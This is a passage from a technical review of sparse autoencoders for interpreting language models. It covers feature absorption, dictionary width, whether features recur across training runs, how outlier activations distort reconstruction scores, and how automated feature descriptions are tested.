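| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

As Bussmann and colleagues widened the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every test, while other designs often got worse. Composition also seemed to decrease. In a separate test, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAEs' directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK SAEs. At higher L0 values, the two kinds of SAE preserved the model's predictions about equally well, but the Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

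For using features as detectors, that is a large gain in exchange for two percentage points of variance. First letters are a favourable test, though, because they are common enough to be represented in an early prefix. More than half of the features come after the fourth prefix. If a broad feature and the narrower features related to it are all in that last group, the nested loss does nothing to prevent absorption between them.

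Chanin and colleagues argued in *Feature Hedging* that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the first prefix is itself a narrow dictionary. Hedging adds some of the narrower concept to the broad feature's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so the two can offset each other. In a test with four artificial concepts, giving the first prefix a weight of 0.25 nearly cancelled both.

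On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each prefix about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. SAEs trained this way beat both standard and equally weighted Matryoshka SAEs at probing and several other tests, but not all. They don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't ensure that two training runs find the same features.

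### The case for wider dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that ordinary SAEs can recover broad and narrow features together if they are wide enough and may use enough active features. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed list of atomic features, with at most K active at once. They then prove that a dictionary of width m, with the right K and close to the lowest possible error, recovers an atomic feature i whenever

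p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Here p_i is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atomic features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. T(m) shrinks as the dictionary widens, so a wider dictionary should keep the common features and add rarer ones. A second theorem, for hierarchies, predicts that a wide enough dictionary has one feature that fires with the broad concept and others that fire with each narrower concept.

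This is compatible with the proof of absorption because the assumptions differ. Chanin and colleagues fixed both concepts at a strength of 1, so one merged direction could represent them perfectly. Peng and colleagues assume that the strengths vary independently, so one direction can't reproduce both. They also fix the number of active features at the correct value, whereas an L1 penalty rewards using fewer.

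The guarantee is weak. If feature frequencies fall in proportion to 1/i², the guaranteed number of features grows only as √m, where m is the dictionary's width, so a dictionary 256 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about 16 times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the guaranteed number.

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 72.6% of directions for Google's gemini-embedding-2 and 69.4% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b had a close match in all five larger SAEs. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions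 of greatest variation.

They then checked three hierarchies with known labels, covering word prefixes, places and species. Average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths for every level of each hierarchy. The prefix "a" is an example of how a broad feature can disappear and return. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of words on which the best "a" feature fired.

| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
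|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the "a" direction. At 131,072, both the broad feature and the narrow ones were present.

These SAEs differed in both width and the number of features that could be active per text, which was 32 for the smaller ones and 128 for the two largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. So the recovery of "a" is better evidence that too few active features cause splitting than that widening the SAE fixes it. This objection applies less to the matches between directions, because the researchers reproduced them with 128 active features at every width.

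Peng and colleagues also found 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow features in their largest Gemini SAE by looking at which features fire together. Some pairs are convincing, such as jazz and John Coltrane. But *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes other work arguing that this firing pattern alone doesn't establish that one concept is a kind of the other.

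Leask and colleagues broke the features of a wide dictionary into those of a narrower one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, breaking narrow dictionaries' features into those of a wide one. In their example, a 4,096-feature SAE had a feature that mixed mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the widest SAE had separate features for them. Either method can produce sensible parts, so its success doesn't show which dictionary has the atomic features. The Transformers example does favour the wider one, because those meanings have little in common except a word.

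### From embeddings to token activations

The theorems apply to any activations that meet their assumptions, but token activations may meet them less well than text embeddings do. The strengths of "music" and "jazz" probably vary a good deal in an embedding, because a text can be mostly about jazz or mention it in passing. A token either is "short" or is not, and its first letter never changes, which is closer to the fixed strengths in the proof of absorption. Token activations also carry exact wording, position and information for predicting the next token, much of which an embedding of a whole text may leave out.

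Most of the evidence from token activations suggests that width has the opposite effect. The 65,000-feature Gemma Scope SAEs had more absorption than the 16,000-feature ones. Peng and colleagues could reply that these SAEs had too few active features, and they suspect the same of Anthropic's large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Absorption was lower at higher L0, which fits that explanation, but letter features also gave more false alarms at high L0, which does not fit unless the high-L0 SAEs were still too narrow or their L0 had already passed the correct value. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on the residual stream, but they name this as a natural next step.

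## Whether a second training run finds the same features

SAE training starts from random weights set by a seed. If a dictionary contains the features a model uses, a second run on the same activations with a different seed should find them again. Researchers can test this without knowing the model's underlying features, and the results have been poor enough to start a dispute about what SAE features are.

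### Counting shared features

Two runs store their features in different orders, so researchers first have to match them up. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. By a simple rule, a feature is shared if its decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in the other run, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. This threshold is far above chance, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions even the closest of 100,000 random directions to a given feature would usually have a cosine below 0.1 with it.

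This rule lets several features match the same partner. Suppose the first run has separate features for words starting with "l" and "L", and the second has a single feature for both. Both narrow features may count as shared, although the second run doesn't separate them. One-to-one matching gives each feature its own partner, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. One of the narrow features then has no good match, even though the second run covers its concept. Comparing decoders alone also ignores when features fire. Both rules can miss a concept that the second run spreads over several directions.

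In practice the two rules match nearly the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of about 98% between the two sets.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter definition of a shared feature. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%, although both runs saw the same data in the same order.

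After seven more runs on Pythia, nine in total, on average about 35% of a run's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap between runs, while longer training raised it.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description of it predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87 (guessing would score about 0.5), but its similarity to its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10.

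Gerasimov and colleagues looked at single features in more detail by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, identical except for their initial weights. An average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. About half reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The split depended on the sparsity rule:

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Features that almost always recur | Features that almost never recur |
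|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty, which later designs dropped because it shrinks features, also made features more repeatable across training runs. Paulo and Belrose found the same advantage for L1. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order on Pythia-160M in their position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. TopK was among the most consistent designs, ahead of ordinary ReLU SAEs.

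The disagreement probably comes from the scoring. Song and colleagues average the absolute cosine similarity over all one-to-one pairs, and their ReLU SAE had many features that rarely fired, which lowered its average. They also tuned each design for consistency. Their TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.80, which doesn't mean that 80% of features recurred. In these SAEs, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

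### Whether more data helps

Dictionaries could differ between runs simply because they were trained on too few examples. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the fraction of features shared with the reference, by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, rose from 2.2% at 5 million activations to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

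Reconstruction converged much earlier than the features did. At 5 million activations, the SAEs already preserved the model's predictions to within 0.7 percentage points of the reference. An SAE can therefore appear fully trained by the usual measures while most of its features are still changing. These changes were not random, since even at 5 million activations the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of features, although the directions were still far apart.

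Ghosh and colleagues did not compare two full-data runs, so we can't tell how close 28.9% is to the highest figure one could expect. Two of the three matched pairs they print have the same index number in both dictionaries. This suggests that the runs started from the same weights, in which case runs with different seeds might share even fewer features. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed and trained on up to 10 billion tokens. The fraction of features that almost never recur fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

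More data can't ensure that a second run finds the same features if the loss has equally good solutions with different features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, a run on reduced data and a run on the full data converge on the same features as the data grow. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features, in any order. A few very large activations are enough to violate this condition.

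### Massive activations and the most important features

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take huge values on a few tokens, often the first one in the text. Early MLP layers produce these values, called massive activations. The activations turn those tokens into attention sinks, which other tokens attend to largely regardless of content.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that outlier activations caused 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models to lie along one direction. They trained small TopK SAEs with several seeds per model, switched off each feature in turn, and ranked the features by how much this harmed the model's predictions.

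In GPT-2, the most important features recurred less often than features picked at random. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. One would expect the opposite, since the data should best determine the directions of important features. Across the five worst-affected models, the number of top-50 features without a match ranged from 43.5 to 48. In the two Gemma 2 models, where the outlier direction was least dominant, only about four to seven of the top 50 had no match.

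The features responsible, between 38 and 106 per model, make up about 1% of each dictionary. They point partly along the outlier direction, and at most 2.6% of them recur. Delisle and Tan call them tiles because several together cover that direction. Some dictionaries also have one or two features that point almost exactly along it, and those recur in every run.

The result depends partly on how a feature is switched off. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activation with another of its own positive values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, but in Pythia-1.4B still only 27.5% did. The low recurrence is partly due to the importance ranking, but it still matters because setting features to zero is common practice.

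### Why TopK allows this and L1 discourages it

Let v be the outlier direction and suppose a token's activation is 100v. One feature pointing along v can rebuild it with a strength of 100. So can a pair of features that lean away from v in opposite ways:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. With θ = 60 degrees, cos θ is 0.5, and giving both features a strength of 100 returns 100v exactly, because the two u parts cancel. Another run can do the same with a different u, and its features can have a cosine of only 0.25 with these. Any u works with any angle below 90 degrees, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions.

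TopK limits only the number of active features. With a limit of 64, the SAE can use either one feature or two, and the loss is zero in both cases, so the initial weights determine which solution it reaches. An L1 penalty grows with total strength, which is 100 for the single aligned feature and 200 for the pair. In general, the pair's total strength is 100 / cos θ, so the penalty pushes θ towards zero, where every run has the same direction.

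The example also explains why such features look important. Switching off d₂ leaves 50v + 87u, so the model loses half the outlier signal and receives a large component along u that was never in the activation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the outlier direction, which alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

Adding an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. This is strong evidence that the lack of a penalty on activation strength causes the problem. However, the L1 penalty did not produce the single tidy feature of the example. The number of partly aligned features rose from about 65 to 1,307, but most of them now recurred.

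### How one direction inflates the reconstruction score

The same outliers distort the fraction of variance unexplained. Squared error adds up over perpendicular directions, so if w is the outlier direction's share of the variance,

FVU = w · FVU_outlier + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

SAEs rebuild the outlier direction almost perfectly, which makes the first term close to zero. Dividing by (1 − w) then gives

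FVU_rest ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

Suppose the outlier direction accounts for a fraction w = 0.99 of the variance, and the SAE captures nearly all of that but only half of the rest. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so it scores 99.5% explained. A dictionary that captured only the outlier direction would still score 99%.

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B are a real example of this. The outlier direction has 99.888% of the variance and the total FVU is 0.00037, so the formula gives 0.00037 / 0.00112, or about 0.33. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave about 33% of the variance outside the outlier direction unexplained. Across nine models, the formula was accurate to within 0.2%.

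Public dictionaries are less affected if their developers dealt with the outliers first. The error outside the outlier direction is typically about twice the total FVU in Gemma Scope 2, but only 2% to 5% above it in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times the total on raw activations and about 1.03 times without the most extreme 0.8% of activations. The second figure is fairer because the Qwen Team had dropped such activations from training. A score of "99% explained" therefore means little unless the developers state how they normalised and filtered the activations.

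### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to remove the outlier direction from the activations the SAE is trained on. Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along that direction before training, then add the exact component back to the SAE's reconstruction so the language model still receives it. The table shows the effect in five of their models. "Before" means an ordinary TopK SAE, and "after" means one trained without the outlier direction.

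| Model | Variance on outlier direction | Top 50 that recur, before → after | All features that recur, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% → 73.0% | 46.6% → 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6.0% → 92.0% | 62.9% → 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 66.2% → 68.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% → 99.5% | 47.8% → 61.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 92.0% → 94.5% | 58.1% → 60.6% |

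The top features' sharing rate rose to between 73% and 99.5% in every model where they had recurred less often than the rest. Reconstruction outside the outlier direction also improved, by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% for the other models. But the sharing rate across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, which suggests that outliers explain the low sharing rate among top features and that the general instability of SAEs has other causes.

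For an existing SAE, leaving the partly aligned features out of the ranking is enough. The next 50 features then recur 77.5% to 96% of the time, without any retraining. These features also seem more useful. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking but worked 32% of the time with the corrected one. The success rate rose from zero to only 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

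Dropping the outlier tokens is simpler but less reliable. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts the outlier direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B because outliers also appear at other positions. A limit on activation length can catch those. Ghosh and colleagues applied such a limit and also dropped the first token, but still found low overlap between small and large runs.

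Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead change how the encoder and decoder relate. If an activation is s·d, where d is a feature's decoder direction, the feature should report a strength of s. Leaving offsets aside, this requires its encoder weights e to satisfy e · d = 1. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and many features end up with a product near zero. Aligned training learns a free vector a and builds the encoder weights from it. For a decoder direction of length 1, the formula is

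e = a + (1 − a · d) d

This makes the product exactly 1 for any a. For example, if d = (1, 0) and a = (0.3, 0.5), then e = (1, 0.5).

On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the method almost eliminated dead features, generally improved reconstruction, and made dictionaries from different seeds more alike. Some of the extra similarity may come from having fewer dead features, which are unlikely to match between runs. The constraint still allows the paired features in the outlier example, because the encoder can reach a product of 1 by adding some of u. Brzozowski and Chung tested only those two models, so it is too early to treat the method as a general fix.

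They also report that archetypal SAEs, an earlier remedy that ties features to typical points in the training data, appeared stable because every run began with the same clusters. A fair test of stability has to vary everything that the seed would normally vary.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of SAEs from several training runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. But the method requires several training runs, and some features became less repeatable again during the final training.

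### What instability implies

Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. Others have drawn stronger or more hopeful conclusions from similar evidence.

One view is that unstable features, those that fail to recur, are artefacts of training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off unstable features did much less harm than switching off stable ones, even when they switched off four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those features fire. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be shallower. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of descriptions of stable features.

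A control experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, they found almost no stable features, yet automated descriptions of the features could still score well. Checking whether features recur across training runs can therefore reveal a failure that is not apparent from readable descriptions. But a feature with little effect is not necessarily an artefact, since a detector for a rare word ending would also have little effect on average.

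Paulo and Belrose's readable orphans suggest instead that the model has more features than one dictionary can hold, and that each run picks up a different sample. The simplest version of this idea fails on their own numbers. If every concept had the same chance of getting a feature, two runs that share 42% would leave 58% unmatched, and the share still unmatched after comparison with eight other runs would be

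0.58⁸ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

They found about 35%. Some features must be nearly certain to appear and others very unlikely, as expected if the model has a long tail of rare concepts. This explanation fits the higher similarity of common features and the earlier finding that most directions in narrow dictionaries of text embeddings reappear in wider ones. It fits less easily with the fall in overlap as dictionaries widen, because drawing more features from a fixed set should make two samples more alike.

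Low overlap between training runs can coexist with good recovery of the true features, at least when the dictionary is too wide. In a test by Song and colleagues with 80 artificial underlying features and an SAE of 160, each run recovered the true directions well, with an average similarity of 0.95. Two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77 because they used the spare features differently. When the SAE had only 80 features for 800 underlying ones, both recovery and agreement were poor (0.75 and 0.60).

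The third view is that runs agree on the subspaces that groups of features span, but not on the feature directions within them. For example, one run might find three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and another might find the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two active features, but no feature has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the other set, so by the usual rule the two runs share no features.

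Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the same features across training runs, using 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the space spanned by unstable features in one run closely matched the space spanned by those in another.

Much of that match could be due to chance, because the unstable features effectively filled about 60% of GPT-2's dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap a great deal. Delisle and Tan compared subspace overlap with chance for features that lean towards the outlier direction. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, GPT-2 scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.36, compared with 0.04. The subspaces agree more than chance would predict but far from completely,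 so the evidence does not fully support the claim that "the subspaces are real and the features are not".

I would not expect one explanation to cover every feature.

### The case for putting consistency first

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If features change with the seed, nobody can reproduce a finding about one of them, and researchers have to describe the dictionary again for each new SAE. Consistency also helps outsiders judge dictionaries trained on private data, where they cannot check the examples.

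A theorem gives some reason to expect separate training runs to find the same features. If no two sparse combinations of features produce the same activation, and the data contain enough different combinations, then any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly must have the same features, up to order and scale. These conditions are hard to meet. For a toy dictionary of 16 features with three active at a time, the theorem uses about 940,000 examples, and this number grows extremely fast with dictionary width. Real SAEs also never reach zero error, and tokens dominated by one outlier direction add very little of the variety the theorem requires.

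Critics reply that a useful decomposition need not be unique, and that demanding stability too early could discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration but want any claim about causes or safety to be supported by measured stability. That seems reasonable, since it requires only one or two extra training runs.

Consistency can't replace the other tests. The training loss rewards absorption and, when L0 is too low, mixed features, so two runs may well share these flaws. Song and colleagues found that the wrong sparsity lowered both consistency and recovery in their artificial data. This is encouraging, but the features in that data were chosen at random and did not tend to occur together as concepts in language do. Even a feature that appears in every run may have the wrong description, and one that appears in a single run needs more evidence before anyone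 builds on it.

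## Checking what a single feature means

SAE training produces features without names, so researchers must work out what each one responds to. Labeling a feature "harmful requests" implies that it fires on harmful requests and little else. Readers will probably also assume that it fires on most harmful requests and affects how the model answers them. Any of these can be false while the others are true, so researchers need to test each one separately.

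### Reading the examples

The quickest check is to run the model on a lot of text and read the passages where the feature fires most strongly. These passages are a small and unusually clean sample of the text it fires on. The Arabic feature described earlier fires mostly on non-Arabic text at its weakest activations, so someone who read only the top twenty passages would think it more specific than it is.

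In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested how the choice of examples affects feature descriptions. They had a language model describe more than 500 features, using either only the text that activated each feature most strongly or text that activated it at all strengths. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise, and a second model could use them to recognise text that did not activate the feature. But that model missed more of the weaker activations, which a researcher who tested only on strong examples would not notice. Sampling at all strengths gave better average scores, though some descriptions became too broad to be useful.

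Examples can also mislead when the sample text lacks certain contexts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the sample never contains "Tom" in any other context, the label will probably be "Tom", and a test on the same kind of text will give it a perfect score. Running the model on "Goodbye Tom" would reveal the mistake, because the feature would not fire.

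### Automated descriptions and their scores

People can't read examples for millions of features, so researchers mostly have language models do it. This is called automated interpretability, and OpenAI introduced it for neurons in 2023. In Paulo and colleagues' version, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the tokens where the feature fires marked and the activation strengths listed, and writes a short description. One feature fired on phrases such as "go back to" and "forced to retreat". The model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

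A second model, the judge, then uses the description to answer questions about other passages. The table compares three ways to do this, with the cost of using Llama as the judge and the correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Method | Question for the judge | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does the feature fire in this passage? | $588 | 0.59 |
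| Fuzzing | Are the marked tokens the ones it fires on? | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | How strongly does it fire on each token? | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

McDougall and colleagues ran a version of detection on Gemma 3 1B and found that features which fire rarely score slightly higher than frequent ones. Rare features may be simpler, but the test may also be easier for them. If a feature fires only on the name of one chemical, it is easy to tell that it doesn't fire on a random passage. A feature that fires on some past-tense verbs is harder to judge, because a random passage is much more likely to contain near misses.

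Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, gave the judge a harder task. The judge must rank three passages on which the feature's activation is low, medium and high. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and grouped the features by their average share of the total activation. The judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and did not appear in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, but it matters because researchers tracing a computation will most often meet the features with the largest shares.

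A high score does not prove that the judge needed the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. In passages where the feature fires, the software marks the strongly firing tokens. In the others, it marks a fixed, usually larger, number of random tokens. A rule that was given this number and only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language-model judges.

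The judges were probably not counting marks, though. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance and a Llama judge did about as well as before. In a separate test on ordinary web text, a judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when given the right descriptions, and 0.01 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among features. The descriptions therefore contain information, but a score of 84% is hard to interpret without a comparison score from shuffled descriptions or a simple counting rule, and even SAEs with random feature directions can score close to trained ones.

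Scores for individual features are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features from each of two models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they changed only the random set of examples drawn from the same text, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so they hide this instability in individual scores. Fuzzing scores, which agreed best with the human raters above, changed a lot when the researchers only reworded the descriptions. Choosing features for a study by their scores is therefore partly random.

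A description can also be accurate but fit more than one feature. "Words starting with L" fits both of the features described earlier, one of which fires on lower-case "l" and the other on upper-case "L". *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes testing each description against the features that fire on the most similar texts. The judge compares a text that activates only the described feature with one that activates only a similar feature, and should pick the first as the better match for the description. If the description were "words starting with L", the judge could only guess, because both texts would fit.

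### False alarms for rare features

Detection and fuzzing tests often use equal numbers of passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't. But Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical SAE feature fires in less than 0.01% of contexts in real text.

Suppose a feature fires on 1 token in 10,000, and a judge using its description is right 95% of the time on both kinds of example. In a million tokens, the feature fires on 100 and is silent on 999,900. The judge's predictions would include

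0.95 × 100 = 95 correct ones

0.05 × 999,900 ≈ 49,995 false alarms

Only 95 of these 50,090 predictions are correct, or about 0.2%. The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses to explain the same problem in other fields, is

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

Here p is how often the feature fires, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of firings that the judge predicts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of tokens where the feature doesn't fire on which the judge wrongly predicts that it does. When p is this small, precision depends almost entirely on the FPR. Raising the TPR from 95% to 100% would leave precision at about 0.2%. For half of the judge's predictions of firing to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

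Showing that a judge's false positive rate (FPR) is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 silent examples without a single error. A test with 100 silent examples is far too small. Even if the judge gets all of them right, its true FPR could be as high as 3%, and precision would then be about 0.3%. Predicting whole passages is easier than predicting tokens, because a 32-token passage has more chances to contain a firing. If no passage contained more than one firing, the same 95% judge would be right about 6% of the time when it predicted a firing.

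Testing a description only on random text doesn't work either, because the feature may never fire on it. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. If the test passages mention neither, a description that covers only Socrates gets a perfect score, because the judge correctly predicts every time that the feature won't fire. Researchers need passages where the feature fires to see what a description leaves out, and a lot of ordinary text to count its false positives.

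Running a language model over that much text takes a lot of compute. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an informal alternative, in which language models turned feature descriptions into regular expressions, patterns that ordinary software can search for quickly. About half of the features checked matched their pattern almost perfectly, and the descriptions of the rest were too broad to varying degrees. This method works for descriptions of particular words or phrases, but it would be hard to write a regular expression for "harmful requests".

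### Whether the feature fires when it should

If a feature does not fire on text that matches its description, the description may be too broad, or the feature may miss part of its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing features without descriptions. They collected 15 passages that activate a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

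The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the problem was in the new texts, human raters compared 62 texts that had not activated such features with real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

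Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries widened, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million. It was somewhat higher in SAEs with more active features per token. Absorption would produce both patterns, since it is worse in wide, sparse dictionaries. However, Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, also became less sensitive as they widened, so absorption may not be the only cause.

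Tian and colleagues computed these averages only over features that fired often enough to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens and that usually still fired when the passage was cut to about 20 tokens. This filter removed 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest, so the figures for the million-feature dictionaries describe only about a fifth of their features, probably the more common and simpler ones.

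Rare features are hard to test with generated text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes text to activate a chosen feature. With eight attempts per feature, it succeeded at least once for 42% of the rarest tenth of features and 74% of the next tenth, compared with 91% to 98% of the more common ones. The features it failed on had fired a median of 2,760 times in ordinary text, so text that activates them does exist. When generated text fails to activate a rare feature, the cause may therefore be the generator.

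### Whether the feature affects the output

The tests so far concern what a feature detects. To find out what it does, researchers change its activation while the model is running and look at how the output changes. Ablation sets the activation to zero, and steering usually raises it.

Features that detect a concept often do not make the model produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores features from Gemma 2 2B and 9B in two ways. Both scores use the 20 tokens that rank highest when the feature's decoder direction is converted directly into a prediction. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much steering with the feature raises the rank and probability of the list's highest-ranked token.

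A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Moderate steering did not make the model write about anything related to "primary", and strong steering made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

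Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Input scores were highest in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, which makes sense because early layers process the incoming text and late layers determine the next token. Features in the middle scored low on both, but they may still act through features in later layers. The scores don't measure such indirect effects because they assume a direct route from the feature to particular tokens.

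Some features are easier to describe by their effect than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, and guessing would score 0.5.

A large effect supports a feature's label only if it is the effect the label implies. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested features that help predict when a model will get a multiple-choice question wrong. Changing them shifted the model's preferences among the answers much more than changing random features did, but there was no clear sign that it corrected more wrong answers. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) also reports anecdotally that some features strongly affected a probe for a grammatical concept without a similar effect on the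 model's text.

Intervening on a feature can also give misleading results. Setting a feature to zero can add something that was never in the activation, as happened with the features partly aligned with an outlier direction. Very strong steering can make the model produce the same words whatever the prompt, so Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal strength, measured by how much the model's predictions change.

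### Predicting which features steer

Anthropic published a note in May 2026 on features that look alike but have different effects. When researchers asked a model what colour grass is, two features from a cross-layer transcoder fired on the word "green". They had similar top examples and promoted similar output tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other changed nothing.

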